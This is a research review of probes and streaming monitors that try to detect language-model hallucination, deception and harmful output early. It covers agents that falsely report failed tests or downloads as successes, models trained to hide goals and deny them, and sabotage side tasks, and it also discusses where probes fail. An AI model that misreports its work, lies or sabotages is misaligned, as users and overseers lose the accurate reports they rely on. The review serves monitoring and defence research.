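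In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict hallucinations, which are false answers that a model gives as fact. They used 500 trivia questions and seven models with 117 million to 7 billion parameters. Before the answer began, the probes' AUROC was 0.66 for Pythia-1.4B and 0.63 for Qwen2.5-7B, two of the larger models, which is too low for a monitor to rely on. They then pushed each model's internal state along the probe's direction at six strengths, but this corrected none of the wrong answers in any of the seven models.

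The signal could still contribute to the errors. Roy and colleagues changed only one layer at one position, and a longer intervention might work. Their measure of success was also demanding, since moving a model's state toward "correct" can't supply an actor's birthplace that the model never learned. Counting how often the intervention changed the answer or led the model to write "I don't know" would better test whether the signal affects the output.

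They also found that the probability a model gave to the tokens of its own answer was a better detector than the best probe in all five models with at least 410 million parameters. (They give the largest gap as 0.157 in AUROC in the text, but the scores in their table differ by at most 0.101.) The probe's remaining advantage is that it can give a weak warning sooner, because the probability can't be calculated until there is an answer.

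Wang and colleagues had slightly more success with harmfulness. They kept the first token and moved its state away from the direction their classifier associated with harm. The share of harmful responses fell from 79% to 70%, but a random change of the same kind lowered it to 74%.

### What a model fixes early

A strong case that a model has settled on an attribute would need three results at the same position. Sampled continuations should nearly always agree on the attribute, a probe should beat a text classifier given the same prefix, and changing the model's internal state should change the attribute in the continuation. None of these studies reports all three for one attribute, but the rhyme results come closest.

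| Attribute | How early it can be read | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Rhyme at the end of a line | At the line break, about 8 tokens ahead | Largely fixed in Gemma-3-27B and some Claude 3.5 Haiku poems; readable but almost unused in other large open models |
| Type of the next story event | About 60 words ahead | Predictable, and better from the state than from the text; steering worked in one of two models |
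| Types of later story events | At least four events ahead | Predictable, but no better from the state than from the text |
| Refusing a request | At the end of the prompt | Predictable, perhaps from the request alone |
| Harmfulness of the response | After one token | Predictable; changing the state had a small effect |
| Length, number of steps, a story's animal | At the end of the prompt | Predictable; no comparison with a text classifier |
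| Whether an answer is correct | At the end of the prompt | Weakly predictable, with conflicting results |

Most of this evidence comes from open models with 70 billion parameters or fewer, and larger models may fix more in advance.

A developer can run the same tests on the software agent. Sampling many continuations from "I ran the test suite and" shows whether the model could still either make or avoid the false claim at that point. A text classifier that reads the log and those words shows how much of the probe's success is possible without access to the model. The developer can then replace the state at "and" with the state from a run in which every test passed. If the report stays the same, the agent is probably using the log again when it writes the result, as Llama does with the rhyming word. The probe's score at "and" would then predict a claim that the model computes only at a later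 word.

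## Reading deception before the false statement

A deception probe that gives a high score at "all 40 tests" could be responding to the agent's knowledge that two tests failed, to its intention to make the user believe they passed, or to text of a kind that often ends in a false report. Research on detecting deception covers all three, often under one name, but they can begin at different words.

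### Four things a deception score could mean

| Target | Where it could first be present in "I ran the test suite and all 40 tests passed" |
|---|---|
| A false sentence | At "passed" |
| A sentence that the model represents as false | At "passed". The model can represent the two failures once it has read the log, but until "passed" there is no claim for them to contradict |
| An intention to mislead | Before "I", if there is one at all |
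| A future deceptive act | Only its probability exists before "passed" (in the invented example, 0.30 at "and" and 0.60 at "tests") |

An agent that misreads the log writes a false sentence without knowing it. One that writes only "38 tests passed" may be misleading the user with a true sentence. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) give the example of an actor who knowingly says false things to an audience that isn't fooled. They reserve "strategic deception" for systematic attempts to give someone a false belief to bring about some outcome, and they doubt that many published test cases qualify. In one such case, Gemini 2.5 Pro plays a secret service agent whom the President questions about a security breach. Its answer describes the character's posture and steady voice, as a story would, but would count as dishonest under the benchmark's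 rules.

Because intentions are so hard to establish, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) trains probes to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that the model believes to be false. The paper accepts three kinds of evidence for a belief: the text in front of the model clearly states the fact, the model itself states it when nothing pushes it to say otherwise, or its training required it to learn the fact. The agent's log shows that two tests failed, so its report counts as a knowing falsehood, and we can establish this without examining the model's internals. Lies about a hidden goal are harder to identify. In one experiment, two models deny having the same goal, but only one of them has it, so no one could tell from the text alone which model is lying.

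A guard model that has read the log can catch the false claim in the test report at the word "passed", so a probe is worth adding mainly if it warns earlier.

### Where deception probes read

Probes trained on plain true and false statements usually read the last token of the statement or the marker that ends the model's turn. In the agent's case, such a probe would read "passed" or a later token, so it can detect the false claim but can't prevent it.

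Other probes score every token of the response and average the scores. A monitor then has a score as early as "I", but a high average doesn't show that the early scores were high. In a long report, the high average can come entirely from words after the false claim.

A third method is to ask the model about what it has already said or done. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) ask the model after its response whether it lied, and their probe reads the model's state at its "yes" or "no". Hollinsworth and colleagues ask an agent after each step of its work whether it did anything the user had not asked for. They fill in "Yes" and "No" in turn as the answer and use the difference between the two scores, which cancels whatever the context adds to both.

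Hollinsworth and colleagues' best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on tasks in which the system prompt told some agents to carry out a hidden side task. They counted every step before the first side-task action as a negative, even though the agent already had its instructions, so a probe that detected the plan before the agent acted on it would have scored lower. The 0.987 therefore measures how well the probe recognizes sabotage that has begun. In the episode the paper plots, the probe's score crosses the threshold just when the sabotage starts.

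At the last token of the prompt, the model hasn't written anything yet, so a probe can detect only an intention or a tendency. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) tested a probe at this point on two models, which it calls the Liar and the Fanatic. The probe flagged the Liar in 96% of cases and the Fanatic in only 33%. A model whose training has made harmful behavior seem justified may show no internal sign of concealment.

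There is direct evidence that a model can form a lie this early when the prompt asks for one. In *Can LLMs Lie?*, Huan, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) told Llama-3.1-8B to lie about the capital of Australia. At the tokens that mark the start of the model's turn, before the first word of the answer, its intermediate layers produced candidates such as "Sydney" and "Melbourne". On 200 such questions, disabling part of the computation at those tokens in roughly the first 15 layers often made the model tell the truth. Disabling 12 of its 1,024 attention heads reduced lying to about the rate of its ordinary mistakes. But the answers were only a word or so long, and anyone who read the instruction to lie could also have predicted a lie.

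### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

The best-known deception probe comes from Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025). They placed the same factual statements after an instruction to be honest and after one to be dishonest, then trained a linear probe to identify the instruction from the model's internal states at the statement's tokens. They left out the last five tokens of each statement, so the probe trained on sentences that could still end truthfully or falsely.

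Because the two halves of the training data differ in what the model was told to do, the data is better suited to early warning than a set of finished lies. However, the probe may have learned only to recognize the instruction.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues set the threshold so that the probe would flag 1% of ordinary chat responses, and reported that it caught at least 96% of deceptive ones. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying an apparent error in the released code, which set the threshold from the scores of single tokens and then applied it to averages over whole responses. When they set the threshold from averages, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses in a set of role-play scenarios instead of 96%. A streaming monitor acts on single tokens, so a threshold set from whole-response averages would be wrong for it.

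More seriously, instructed lies may be a poor guide to other lies. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to have a hidden behavior and deny it. One, for example, assumes the user is female but claims not to know the user's gender. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed. Guessing scores 0.5. Probes of Goldowsky-Dill's design had a median of 0.85 on lies induced by a prompt and 0.52 on the trained lies. The probe that reads the answer to "did you lie?" fell from 0.81 to 0.65. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap for another detector, which separated instructed deception from truth almost perfectly but barely distinguished spontaneous deception from truth.

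More varied training data seems to help. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on 152,980 transcripts, nearly all artificial. The probes had an AUROC above 0.90 on five of eight models with hidden goals. Seven of the eight models came from Cooney and colleagues. But the probability each model assigned to "yes" or "no" on the follow-up question worked about as well, with a median AUROC of 0.913 compared with 0.908 for the probes.

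### Predicting an agent's deception several steps ahead

In *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to predict spontaneous deception from an agent's hidden states before it showed in the agent's behavior. The agent ran on Qwen3-14B. At each step, it wrote a response or called a tool and then received a result.

The tasks follow five designs from *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025). In each, something goes wrong that an honest agent would report. The five problems are a broken file-reading tool, a file that doesn't contain the answer, a file that won't open when one with a similar name will, a missing tool for a download the agent needs, and a file to download that doesn't exist. Nobody tells the agent to lie. A run counts as deceptive if the final report makes the task look more successful than it was, so an agent that makes up data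 and admits it counts as honest.

Li and colleagues trained the detector on 1,500 runs and tested it on 500, with each set split evenly between honest and deceptive runs. In every run they identified the decisive step, the first at which the agent's behavior shows whether it is being honest or deceptive. For example, the agent might create a fake file or admit that the download failed. The detector receives only hidden states from earlier steps.

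It averages those states over the tokens in each step and then over the steps, separately for each layer. A small neural network then learns a measure of similarity that puts the honest and deceptive training runs as far apart as possible. The score of a new run is

score = distance from the honest runs − distance from the deceptive runs

where "distance" is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical measure of how much two sets of points differ. A higher score means that the run looks more like the deceptive ones.

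| Steps the detector sees | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All steps before the decisive one | 89.4% |
| The same, without the last four | 84.9% |
| The same, without the last seven | 90.4% |
| The first step of the run | 51.2% |
| The first ten steps of the run | 80.0% |

Each of the top three figures comes from a detector trained for that window. For the bottom two, Li and colleagues applied all eight of their trained detectors, unchanged, to the start of each run and averaged the results. After ten steps, the eight detectors' results ranged from 74.4% to 85.3%.

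One sentence in the paper appears to put most detectors near chance again after eleven steps, but "eleven" is probably a misprint for "one". The average after one step is 51.2%, the sentence contrasts its figure with the good results after ten steps, and the next sentence describes a consistent upward trend. If the drop is real, the most likely cause is that few runs last that long, so a small number determine the score.

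### What else could explain the result

A live monitor can count the steps the agent has taken but not those remaining before the decisive one, so finding the point seven steps before it requires the finished run. The figures counted from the start are therefore closer to what a monitor would get in use, and they are lower. But 51.2% after one step doesn't show that the first state contains no warning, because Li and colleagues trained none of the detectors on first steps alone.

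The 89.4% for the full window and the 90.4% without the last seven steps cover different runs. Only runs with at least eight steps before the decisive one have anything left after losing seven, so the 90.4% comes from long runs, probably most of them download tasks. These seem to be easier to classify. All eight detectors did better on the shortest window (88.7% to 91.4%) than on the full one (78.2% to 89.4%). The rise can't mean that the outcome was clearer earlier, because the full window includes everything in the shorter one. The paper doesn't report how many runs each figure covers.

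Honest and deceptive runs may also differ in length. The states in a run with six failed attempts reflect those attempts, so a detector could rely partly on how long the agent has been trying. Li and colleagues don't report how well the number of steps alone would predict the outcome. Length is a weaker explanation for the 80.0% result after ten steps, since all the runs compared there have taken ten steps.

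The detector may also be relying on task type. Guo and colleagues found that agents hid an irrelevant file more often than a broken tool. If Qwen3-14B behaves similarly, recognizing the type of task already gives a detector a clue to the outcome. Li and colleagues added a penalty that encourages their detector to treat honest runs of different task types alike, and to do the same for deceptive runs. But if most runs of one type are deceptive, the type still predicts the label. Reporting the AUROC within each type would show how much this matters.

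The text of the prompt could also explain much of the result. The agent ran at temperature zero, so a given prompt normally produces the same run each time, and the honest and deceptive runs come from different prompts. The detector may have learned which requests tend to lead to deception. For example, Guo and colleagues found that agents deceive more often when the user demands a strict output format or gives several tasks at once. A text classifier trained on the prompt and the same steps would test this, but Li and colleagues don't report one.

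*AgentDecept* (2026) shows how far text can go. Its probe for falsified results had an AUROC of 0.979 on runs by Gemini, but it read the hidden states of a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, as that model reread the runs. The signal must have been in the text, since the probe had no access to Gemini's states. (At a threshold that flagged 1% of neutral turns, it caught only 18.9% of the deceptive runs.)

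Li and colleagues point out that their labels record observable behavior, not intent, so an agent that mistakes an error message for a success would count as deceptive. Their detector predicts a future deceptive act, which is one of the four targets.

### Steering the agent toward honesty

Li and colleagues also tried to change the outcome. They computed the average difference between honest and deceptive states for each task type, then averaged these differences across types. They added the result to the agent's states at every layer whenever the detector flagged a run.

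| Without steering | Flagged by the detector | Honest after steering | Deceptive after steering | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 250 deceptive runs | 216 | 121 (56.0%) | 88 | 7 |
| 250 honest runs | 48 | 35 | 13 | 0 |

With steering, the share of honest runs in the whole test set rose from 50.0% to 71.6%. At temperature zero, repeating a run without steering should give the same outcome, so chance is unlikely to explain the change. But the paper includes no comparison with a random push of the same size, and 13 honest runs became deceptive although the push was toward honesty, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the agent. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) also found that success at detecting deception and success at controlling it don't always go together, so successful steering wouldn't by itself show that the detector had found the cause.

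The benefit depends heavily on half of the test runs being deceptive. If only 50 runs in 1,000 were deceptive and the rates in the table stayed the same, the detector would flag 43 of them and 182 of the 950 honest runs. Steering would then turn about 24 deceptive runs honest and about 49 honest runs deceptive. At these rates, steering reduces deception overall only if at least about one run in ten is deceptive to begin with.

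### Lie detectors that track something else

*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) separated truth from what usually accompanies it, and eight earlier lie detectors did badly. Three models answered 1,486 factual questions twice, once as a helpful assistant and once as one of 15 characters, such as a conspiracy theorist who believes the 1969 Moon landing was staged. An answer counts as a lie if it contradicts the model's answer as the assistant. The probes read completed answers, so the study doesn't test early detection.

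In the first test, each answer follows the prompt that produced it, so a probe can succeed by recognizing the prompt. In the second, both answers follow the character's prompt. Three further tests use other questions and make the false answer attractive because it is more probable, matches a character's private belief, or obeys a formatting rule that the true answer breaks. In an example of the formatting rule, the prompt demands a number in square brackets, and the two answers to 7 + 6 are "(13)" and "[11]".

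The table gives the results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each figure is the chance that the probe ranks a true answer as more honest than a false one.

| What the probe learned from | Own prompts | Same prompt | False answer more probable | Character believes false answer | False answer obeys format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements, set in a chat | 0.90 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
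| Instructions to be honest or dishonest (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.17 |
| Role-play with a motive to lie (Goldowsky-Dill) | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.39 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" (Cooney) | 0.90 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| True and false answers to the same prompt | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
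| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.05 |
| "Yes" and "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 0.96 |

The first two rows are versions of one probe. A figure below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank the lie as the more honest answer. Every probe but the last scored below 0.5 in the formatting test, and the last did so in the first test. The probes that failed the formatting test appear to treat disobedience as a sign of lying. If a user asks the agent to report in the form "all N tests passed" and some tests failed, a truthful report has to break the format, and such a probe might rate it as more deceptive than the false one.

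A probe's score also depends on which token it reads. Moving the probe in the first row from the last token of the statement to the end-of-turn marker raised its score on the first test from 0.63 to 0.90.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe, adding questions for which the system prompt requires the wrong answer. It scored 0.98 on each of the first two tests and 1.00 on the other three. They had designed it with those three tests in mind, so the 0.98 with the same prompt is more impressive. There are probably other confounders that nobody has found. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.99 on all three extra tests, but only 0.17 when both answers followed the character's prompt.

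Some of the low scores here may not be failures. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, and had so much trouble convincing it otherwise that they think the prompt changed what the model believed. If a prompt can do that, a probe that ranks a flat-earther character's answers as honest may be correctly detecting the character's belief. Von Klinski and colleagues use the assistant's belief as the standard because a false answer can harm users whatever the model's reason for giving it. That is sensible for a monitor, but it means a high score doesn't necessarily indicate an intention to mislead.

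In the study's first test, the honest and deceptive runs came from different prompts, and most of the older probes seemed to work well. Several of them failed once the prompt was the same. The study didn't include the detector from *Before Agent Tells The Lie*, but that detector's honest and deceptive runs also came from different prompts.

### What an early score can justify

For runs similar to those used for testing, a score at "all 40 tests" can justify a forecast of how often runs with that score end in a false report. This is enough reason to take steps that do little harm if the forecast is wrong. The service could hold back the report until it is complete, have a program compare it with the log, or pass the run to a stronger monitor.

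The same score can't justify telling the user that the agent is lying, because the agent hasn't made a false claim at that word. The score also doesn't show that the agent intends to make one. To show intent, the score would have to still distinguish honest runs from deceptive ones when both start from the same prompt, beat a classifier that reads the same text, and identify an internal state that changes the report when someone alters that state. No detector described here has met all three conditions on spontaneous deception.

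## Labelling partial text and training the monitor

A developer who wants to catch false test reports can collect finished reports and label each one true or false. But a streaming monitor must give a sensible score to every prefix of a report, including prefixes that contain nothing false yet. The meaning of the monitor's score depends on how the developer turns these labels into training targets for prefixes.

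### One label, many prefixes

The simplest approach copies the label of the finished text to every token in it. Suppose the training data contain two reports that begin "I ran the test suite and all 40 tests". One continues with "passed" and is labelled 1, for false. The other continues with "ran, but two failed" and is labelled 0. A probe reads the same hidden state at "tests" in both reports, so it must give both the same score.

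Developers usually train probes to minimize cross-entropy, a penalty of −log p when the label is 1 and −log(1 − p) when it is 0. At "tests", the two reports together cost

−log p − log(1 − p)

With natural logarithms, this is 2.41 if p is 0.9 or 0.1, and reaches its minimum of 1.39 if p is 0.5. The same holds at every earlier token, back to "I".

Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a fault, because the shared opening is harmless and the probe should score it as harmless. Whether it is one depends on what the score is for. If 70 of 100 training reports with this opening turned out false, a score of 0.7 would minimise cross-entropy, and 0.7 is the probability that a training report with this opening is false. Copying labels therefore trains the probe to forecast the outcome, using one continuation per text.

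That forecast is correct only for the mix of texts in the training data. If half of the training reports are false, the probe learns to give about 0.5 at "I", even if only one live report in a thousand is false. Kavumba and colleagues make a similar objection to copied labels, which mark words like "The" and "This" as unsafe whenever an unsafe response starts with them.

### Marking the harmful words

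Another option is to label each token separately, as Li and colleagues did for the FineHarm dataset in *From Judgment to Interference*. They started with about 43,600 responses, each already labelled as a whole, and looked for a low-effort way to find the harmful words in them.

They first compared two versions of a language model, one with safety training and one without, and marked words to which the two gave very different probabilities. They then asked GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, to make each response harmless by deleting as few words as possible, and marked the deleted words. After checking the results by hand, they rejected both methods.

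In the method the researchers kept, a language model split each response into sentences and labelled every sentence. The researchers discarded responses whose sentence labels contradicted the label of the whole response, which left about 29,000 responses. A program then marked the nouns, verbs and adjectives in each harmful sentence as harmful, and all other words as harmless. In the harmful responses to harmful prompts, 46% of the sentences and 33% of the words were labelled harmful.

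The monitor they trained on FineHarm gives each token a score, and during training it also scores the whole response from the state at the last token. The training loss has one part for each kind of score and a third part that keeps them consistent. If c is the score of the whole response and m is the highest token score, the third part is

−log(1 − c + c × m)

Suppose c is 0.9, so the model rates the response as harmful, but the highest token score is 0.2. The penalty is then 1.27. If one token's score rises to 0.9, the penalty falls to 0.09. The penalty therefore discourages the model from rating a response as harmful unless it also rates at least one token as harmful.

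For comparison, Li and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier with 7 billion parameters on complete responses and then applied it to growing prefixes. It wrongly flagged 37% of harmless responses, while their monitor of the same size, trained on partial text, wrongly flagged 2%. The monitor also caught 97% of harmful responses, so training on partial text helped. These figures measure whether the verdict on each response was correct, but they don't show whether the monitor flagged a response at the right word.

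FineHarm's labels can't be more precise than a sentence. In "I ran the test suite and all 40 tests passed", the method would label "ran", "test", "suite" and "tests" harmful as well as "passed", although the report is still true at "suite". In the honest version of the report, it would label the same words harmless. Training would again pair identical prefixes ending at "tests" with labels of both 1 and 0, so cross-entropy would push the probe's score there toward 0.5.

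Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, argue that token labels are expensive and teach monitors to react to keywords. They had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. Li and colleagues' monitor and Qwen3Guard-Stream, the streaming version of Qwen3Guard, both learned from token labels, and both tended to fire well before the marked token. Fang and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to alarming words. But a monitor that could forecast harm would also fire early on responses that later turn harmful. To tell which explanation is right, they would need to test the monitors on harmless responses with the same openings.

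Their own method needs labels only for whole texts. It applies a sparse autoencoder to a finished-text guard and finds the features whose peak activation differs most between safe and unsafe texts. It keeps the top 32 and adds up their weighted activations at each token. The method had an average F1 of 84.3 on three sets of responses, compared with 77.0 for the next-best streaming guard. Its lead comes entirely from one set, where it scored 88.8 against 63.7. On the other two it averaged about 82, slightly less than the other guard's 84.

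### Sampling continuations and judging the prefix

Qwen Team labelled the tokens for Qwen3Guard-Stream automatically. For each token in an unsafe or controversial response, they applied two tests to the text up to and including that token.

1. Several language models continue the prefix, and a guard model judges each completed response. The prefix passes if at least 85% of the completed responses are unsafe or controversial.
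2. A larger model, with 235 billion parameters, reads only the prefix and judges whether it is unsafe as it stands. Its instructions tell it not to predict what comes next.

The first token whose prefix passes both tests is the boundary. That token and all later ones get the label of the whole response, and all earlier tokens count as safe. The Qwen Team chose the 85% threshold because it agreed well with human judgments in pilot experiments.

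The first test estimates the outcome probability. Used alone, it would label a harmless prefix unsafe whenever the models were very likely to continue it harmfully, which can happen at the first word of the answer to a dangerous request. Qwen Team added the second test to prevent this, so the final label is deliberately a judgment of the text so far rather than a forecast.

The first test is useful because the judge in the second test sometimes makes mistakes, such as flagging an insult that most continuations turn into a quotation. If the judge were always right, the first test would be unnecessary. No continuation can remove harmful instructions, so every completed response would be unsafe. The threshold has to be below 100% because the guard that judges the completed responses will miss some harmful ones.

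With these labels, the two test reports no longer conflict. Both are labelled "safe" at "all 40 tests", so cross-entropy pushes the score there toward 0. But these labels don't train the monitor to fire before "passed", so we can't expect it to prevent the false claim.

Kavumba and colleagues use only the sampled continuations, without the second test. Their guard, StreamGuard, learns to predict the average harm score of the responses completed from each prefix. They sampled four continuations from each of four models, or 16 per prefix. If half of a prefix's possible continuations are harmful, the standard error of its target is 0.125. Individual targets are therefore quite noisy, but the errors tend to cancel out when a guard learns from many similar prefixes. At the last token, the target is the label of the finished response.

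StreamGuard had an average F1 of 81.9 on six sets of responses, compared with 80.4 for a Qwen3Guard-Stream model of similar size. On harmless answers to alarming-sounding questions, their false positive rates were almost the same, at 4.5% and 4.6%. The two guards were built from different language models and trained on different texts, so the labels may not explain the 1.5-point gap in F1. StreamGuard's targets also come from Qwen3Guard's judgments of the continuations, so it inherits that model's standard for harm, including its errors.

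*FreoStream* (2026) also identifies the missing future tokens as a weakness of guards that judge a response token by token. Forecasting is one way to compensate, but it can only estimate the probability of harm.

### Using the whole-text label where it fits

Cunningham and colleagues keep the label of the whole exchange at every token but change how much each token counts. Their probe first computes a raw score, zₜ = w · hₜ + b, at each position. During training, it then averages the raw scores over 16 tokens:

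z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Averaging prevents a single odd token from looking like strong evidence of harm. The loss for a text with label y is a weighted sum of the cross-entropy at each position:

loss = Σ qₜ × cross-entropy(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

qₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The weights qₜ add up to 1 over the text, and positions with high scores get most of the weight. The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1. This temperature is separate from the one used when a model samples words.

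For example, four positions might have averaged scores of −3, −3, −3 and 2. The exponentials of these scores are 0.05, 0.05, 0.05 and 7.39, so the first three positions have weights of about 0.007 each and the last has 0.98. If the text is harmful, the cross-entropy is 3.05 at each of the first three positions and 0.13 at the last. If the text is harmless, the cross-entropy is 0.05 at each of the first three and 2.13 at the last.

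| Label of the whole text | Plain average of the four losses | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.32 | 0.18 |
| Harmless | 0.57 | 2.09 |

In the harmful text, the probe correctly gives the opening a low score and the harmful part a high one. The plain average penalizes the low scores heavily, while the weighted loss barely does. In the harmless text, the high score at the end is a false alarm, and weighting makes the penalty for it almost four times as large. This suits a streaming monitor, because one false alarm is enough to cut off a harmless response.

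The weighted loss also trains the probe to detect the harm itself. If the probe gives all four positions in a harmful text a score of −3, they count equally and the loss is 3.05. Raising the score at any position would reduce this loss. But raising it in an opening that harmless texts share would cause false alarms and increase the loss on those texts, so the total loss falls most when the score rises where harmful texts differ from harmless ones.

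Cunningham and colleagues tested the method using a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 against about 7,000 attempts to get the model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of a collection of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Removing either the weighting or the averaging made the probe worse, and removing both made it worse still. A window of about 16 tokens worked best.

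They also tried a loss in which the score at each token is the highest score so far. This matches how a monitor works, since a response stays stopped once it triggers an alarm. But training then adjusts only the highest-scoring position, which can make learning difficult, and the results were worse. They were still worse when training started with ordinary scores and gradually switched to the highest score so far.

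Averaging can delay or miss the detection of harms that take only a few words. If the raw score jumps from −3 to 5 at the onset and stays there, the 16-token average doesn't rise above 0 until the seventh token. If it jumps to 10 for only one token, the average reaches just −2.2. The delay matters less for dangerous instructions, which usually run for many sentences, than for a false report, which may need only the word "passed".

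The weighted loss also can't ensure that the probe detects harm in the response itself. If nearly every exchange with a certain kind of prompt is labelled harmful, the probe can score highly by recognizing the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did, which is consistent with the probe relying partly on the topic.

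*Kelp* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses another method that needs only whole-response labels. Its loss pushes the scores of the first ten tokens toward harmless and those of the last ten toward the response's label. For the tokens in between, it favors scores that change rarely and never fall. (The printed formula penalizes rises instead of falls, which is probably a sign error.) The loss gives the monitor a rough starting point for the harm without anyone having to label it.

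A score that never falls suits recognition but not forecasting, because a correct forecast has to fall when the agent follows "all 40 tests" with a truthful ending. Kelp's loss also treats the start of every response as harmless, so the monitor is trained on wrong labels when the first sentence is already harmful.

Li and colleagues trained and tested on responses written by the model they were monitoring, and any developer of a probe should do the same. In many earlier datasets, the responses came from other models or from people, so a probe learned from states that the monitored model might never produce in its own writing.

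### A guard that learned to judge the prompt

A developer can also write training texts so that the onset is known. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), a report by the company Astroware on its own product, describes a guard model with 0.8 billion parameters that reads the prompt and scores each token of the response. In training, tokens before the onset are labelled "safe" and the rest "unsafe". When a response changes from safe to unsafe, errors within 16 tokens of the onset count several times as much as other errors, to teach the guard when to fire.

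The first training corpus had 478,532 responses from a range of language models. Some had less safety training than usual, so they would comply with harmful requests. Another model identified the onset by quoting the first passage that made the response unsafe. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses, 97.8% (141,599) were unsafe from the first token, because models that comply readily tend to begin answering at once. Kelp's assumption about the first ten tokens would have been wrong for nearly all of these responses.

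If the harmful responses in the training data are nearly always harmful from the first token, the label almost never changes partway through a response. A guard can then get a low loss by setting its score at the start, mainly from the prompt, and keeping it to the end. Labelling where the harm begins doesn't prevent this, because nearly all of those labels fall on the first token.

Lenin and colleagues tested for this shortcut with 332 matched pairs of responses. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, but one becomes harmful partway through while the other stays safe.

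| Responses that the guard flagged | Share of pairs |
|---|---|
| Only the harmful one (correct) | 13.9% |
| Both | 45.8% |
| Neither | 40.4% |
| Only the safe one | 0% |

On the harmful responses, the guard's first alarm came a median of 40 tokens before the onset. The guard also flagged almost half of the safe responses, so many of its early alarms must have come from what the harmful and safe responses had in common. Testing only the harmful responses would have made the guard seem better at early warning than it was.

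The guard gave the same verdict on both responses in 86% of pairs, which suggests that it took the shortcut of relying mostly on the prompt. A guard that looked only at the prompt would treat both responses alike and get no pairs right, so the 13.9% suggests that this guard used the response a little. The identical verdicts are better evidence for the shortcut than Lenin and colleagues' argument that a guard that read the responses would sometimes flag only the safe one. That argument isn't convincing, because a guard that read them well would never do so.

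An intermediate version of the guard showed the same problem on public test sets. More than a third of its false alarms came within the first three tokens of the response. At the first token, its average score was 0.59 for safe responses that it went on to flag and 0.24 for the rest. One token of a response contains little evidence, so most of that difference probably came from the prompt.

This shortcut may go unnoticed on other test sets. Qwen Team published 813 unsafe responses for measuring when a guard fires, and Kavumba and colleagues note that the unsafe sentence comes first in 91% of them. A guard that judged only the prompt could do well on this set, and its false alarms wouldn't show because the set contains no safe responses.

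### The corrective data

To correct the guard, Lenin and colleagues collected its mistakes and sorted them into types. These included alarms triggered by the prompt, harmless uses of alarming words ("shoot" in photography, for instance), and responses that refuse at first and then comply. They then generated 106,043 new responses based on these types, following four rules:

- Every safe response has an unsafe counterpart to the same prompt, with similar vocabulary and length.
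- The same language model writes both.
- About half of the unsafe responses start with a safe passage, such as a caveat or a refusal. The harmful continuation is generated separately, so the onset is known exactly.
- A separate model checks both labels.

The first two rules came from failed attempts. In one, Lenin and colleagues relabeled 19,033 borderline responses as safe without adding unsafe counterparts. The guard's false positive rate halved, but its recall, the share of harmful responses it catches, fell by 17 percentage points, apparently because it had learned that whole topics were safe.

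In another attempt, different language models wrote the safe and unsafe responses. The share of matched pairs that the guard got right rose from 13.9% to 88%, but its average F1 on six public test sets rose by only 0.16. Lenin and colleagues think the guard had partly learned to recognize each model's writing style. A high score on matched pairs can therefore mislead if the pairs come from the same process as the training data.

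Even with better pairs, training on the corrective data alone didn't work. In an early round, further training a copy of the guard on this data lowered its F1 from 72.8 to 69.1. Training a new guard on both corpora gave 70.7. The corrected guard relied less on the prompt, but its scores for safe and unsafe responses were closer together, so a single threshold separated them less well.

The solution was to average the two guards. Each parameter in the released model is the mean of its value in the original guard and its value in the corrected one:

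θ(released) = ½ θ(original) + ½ θ(corrected)

The released guard's F1 is 83.6, up from 72.8, and its false alarms on the six test sets fell from 1,465 to 912. Lenin and colleagues chose its thresholds on those same test sets. Choosing them on half of the data and testing on the other half gave an F1 of 83.3, so using the test data to set the thresholds made little difference.

A more serious concern is that Lenin and colleagues designed the corrective data partly to fix the kinds of mistakes the guard had made on the six test sets. They excluded the test responses and near-copies of them from training, but the improvement may still be smaller on other data. The split-half check doesn't address this, because the mistakes came from both halves.

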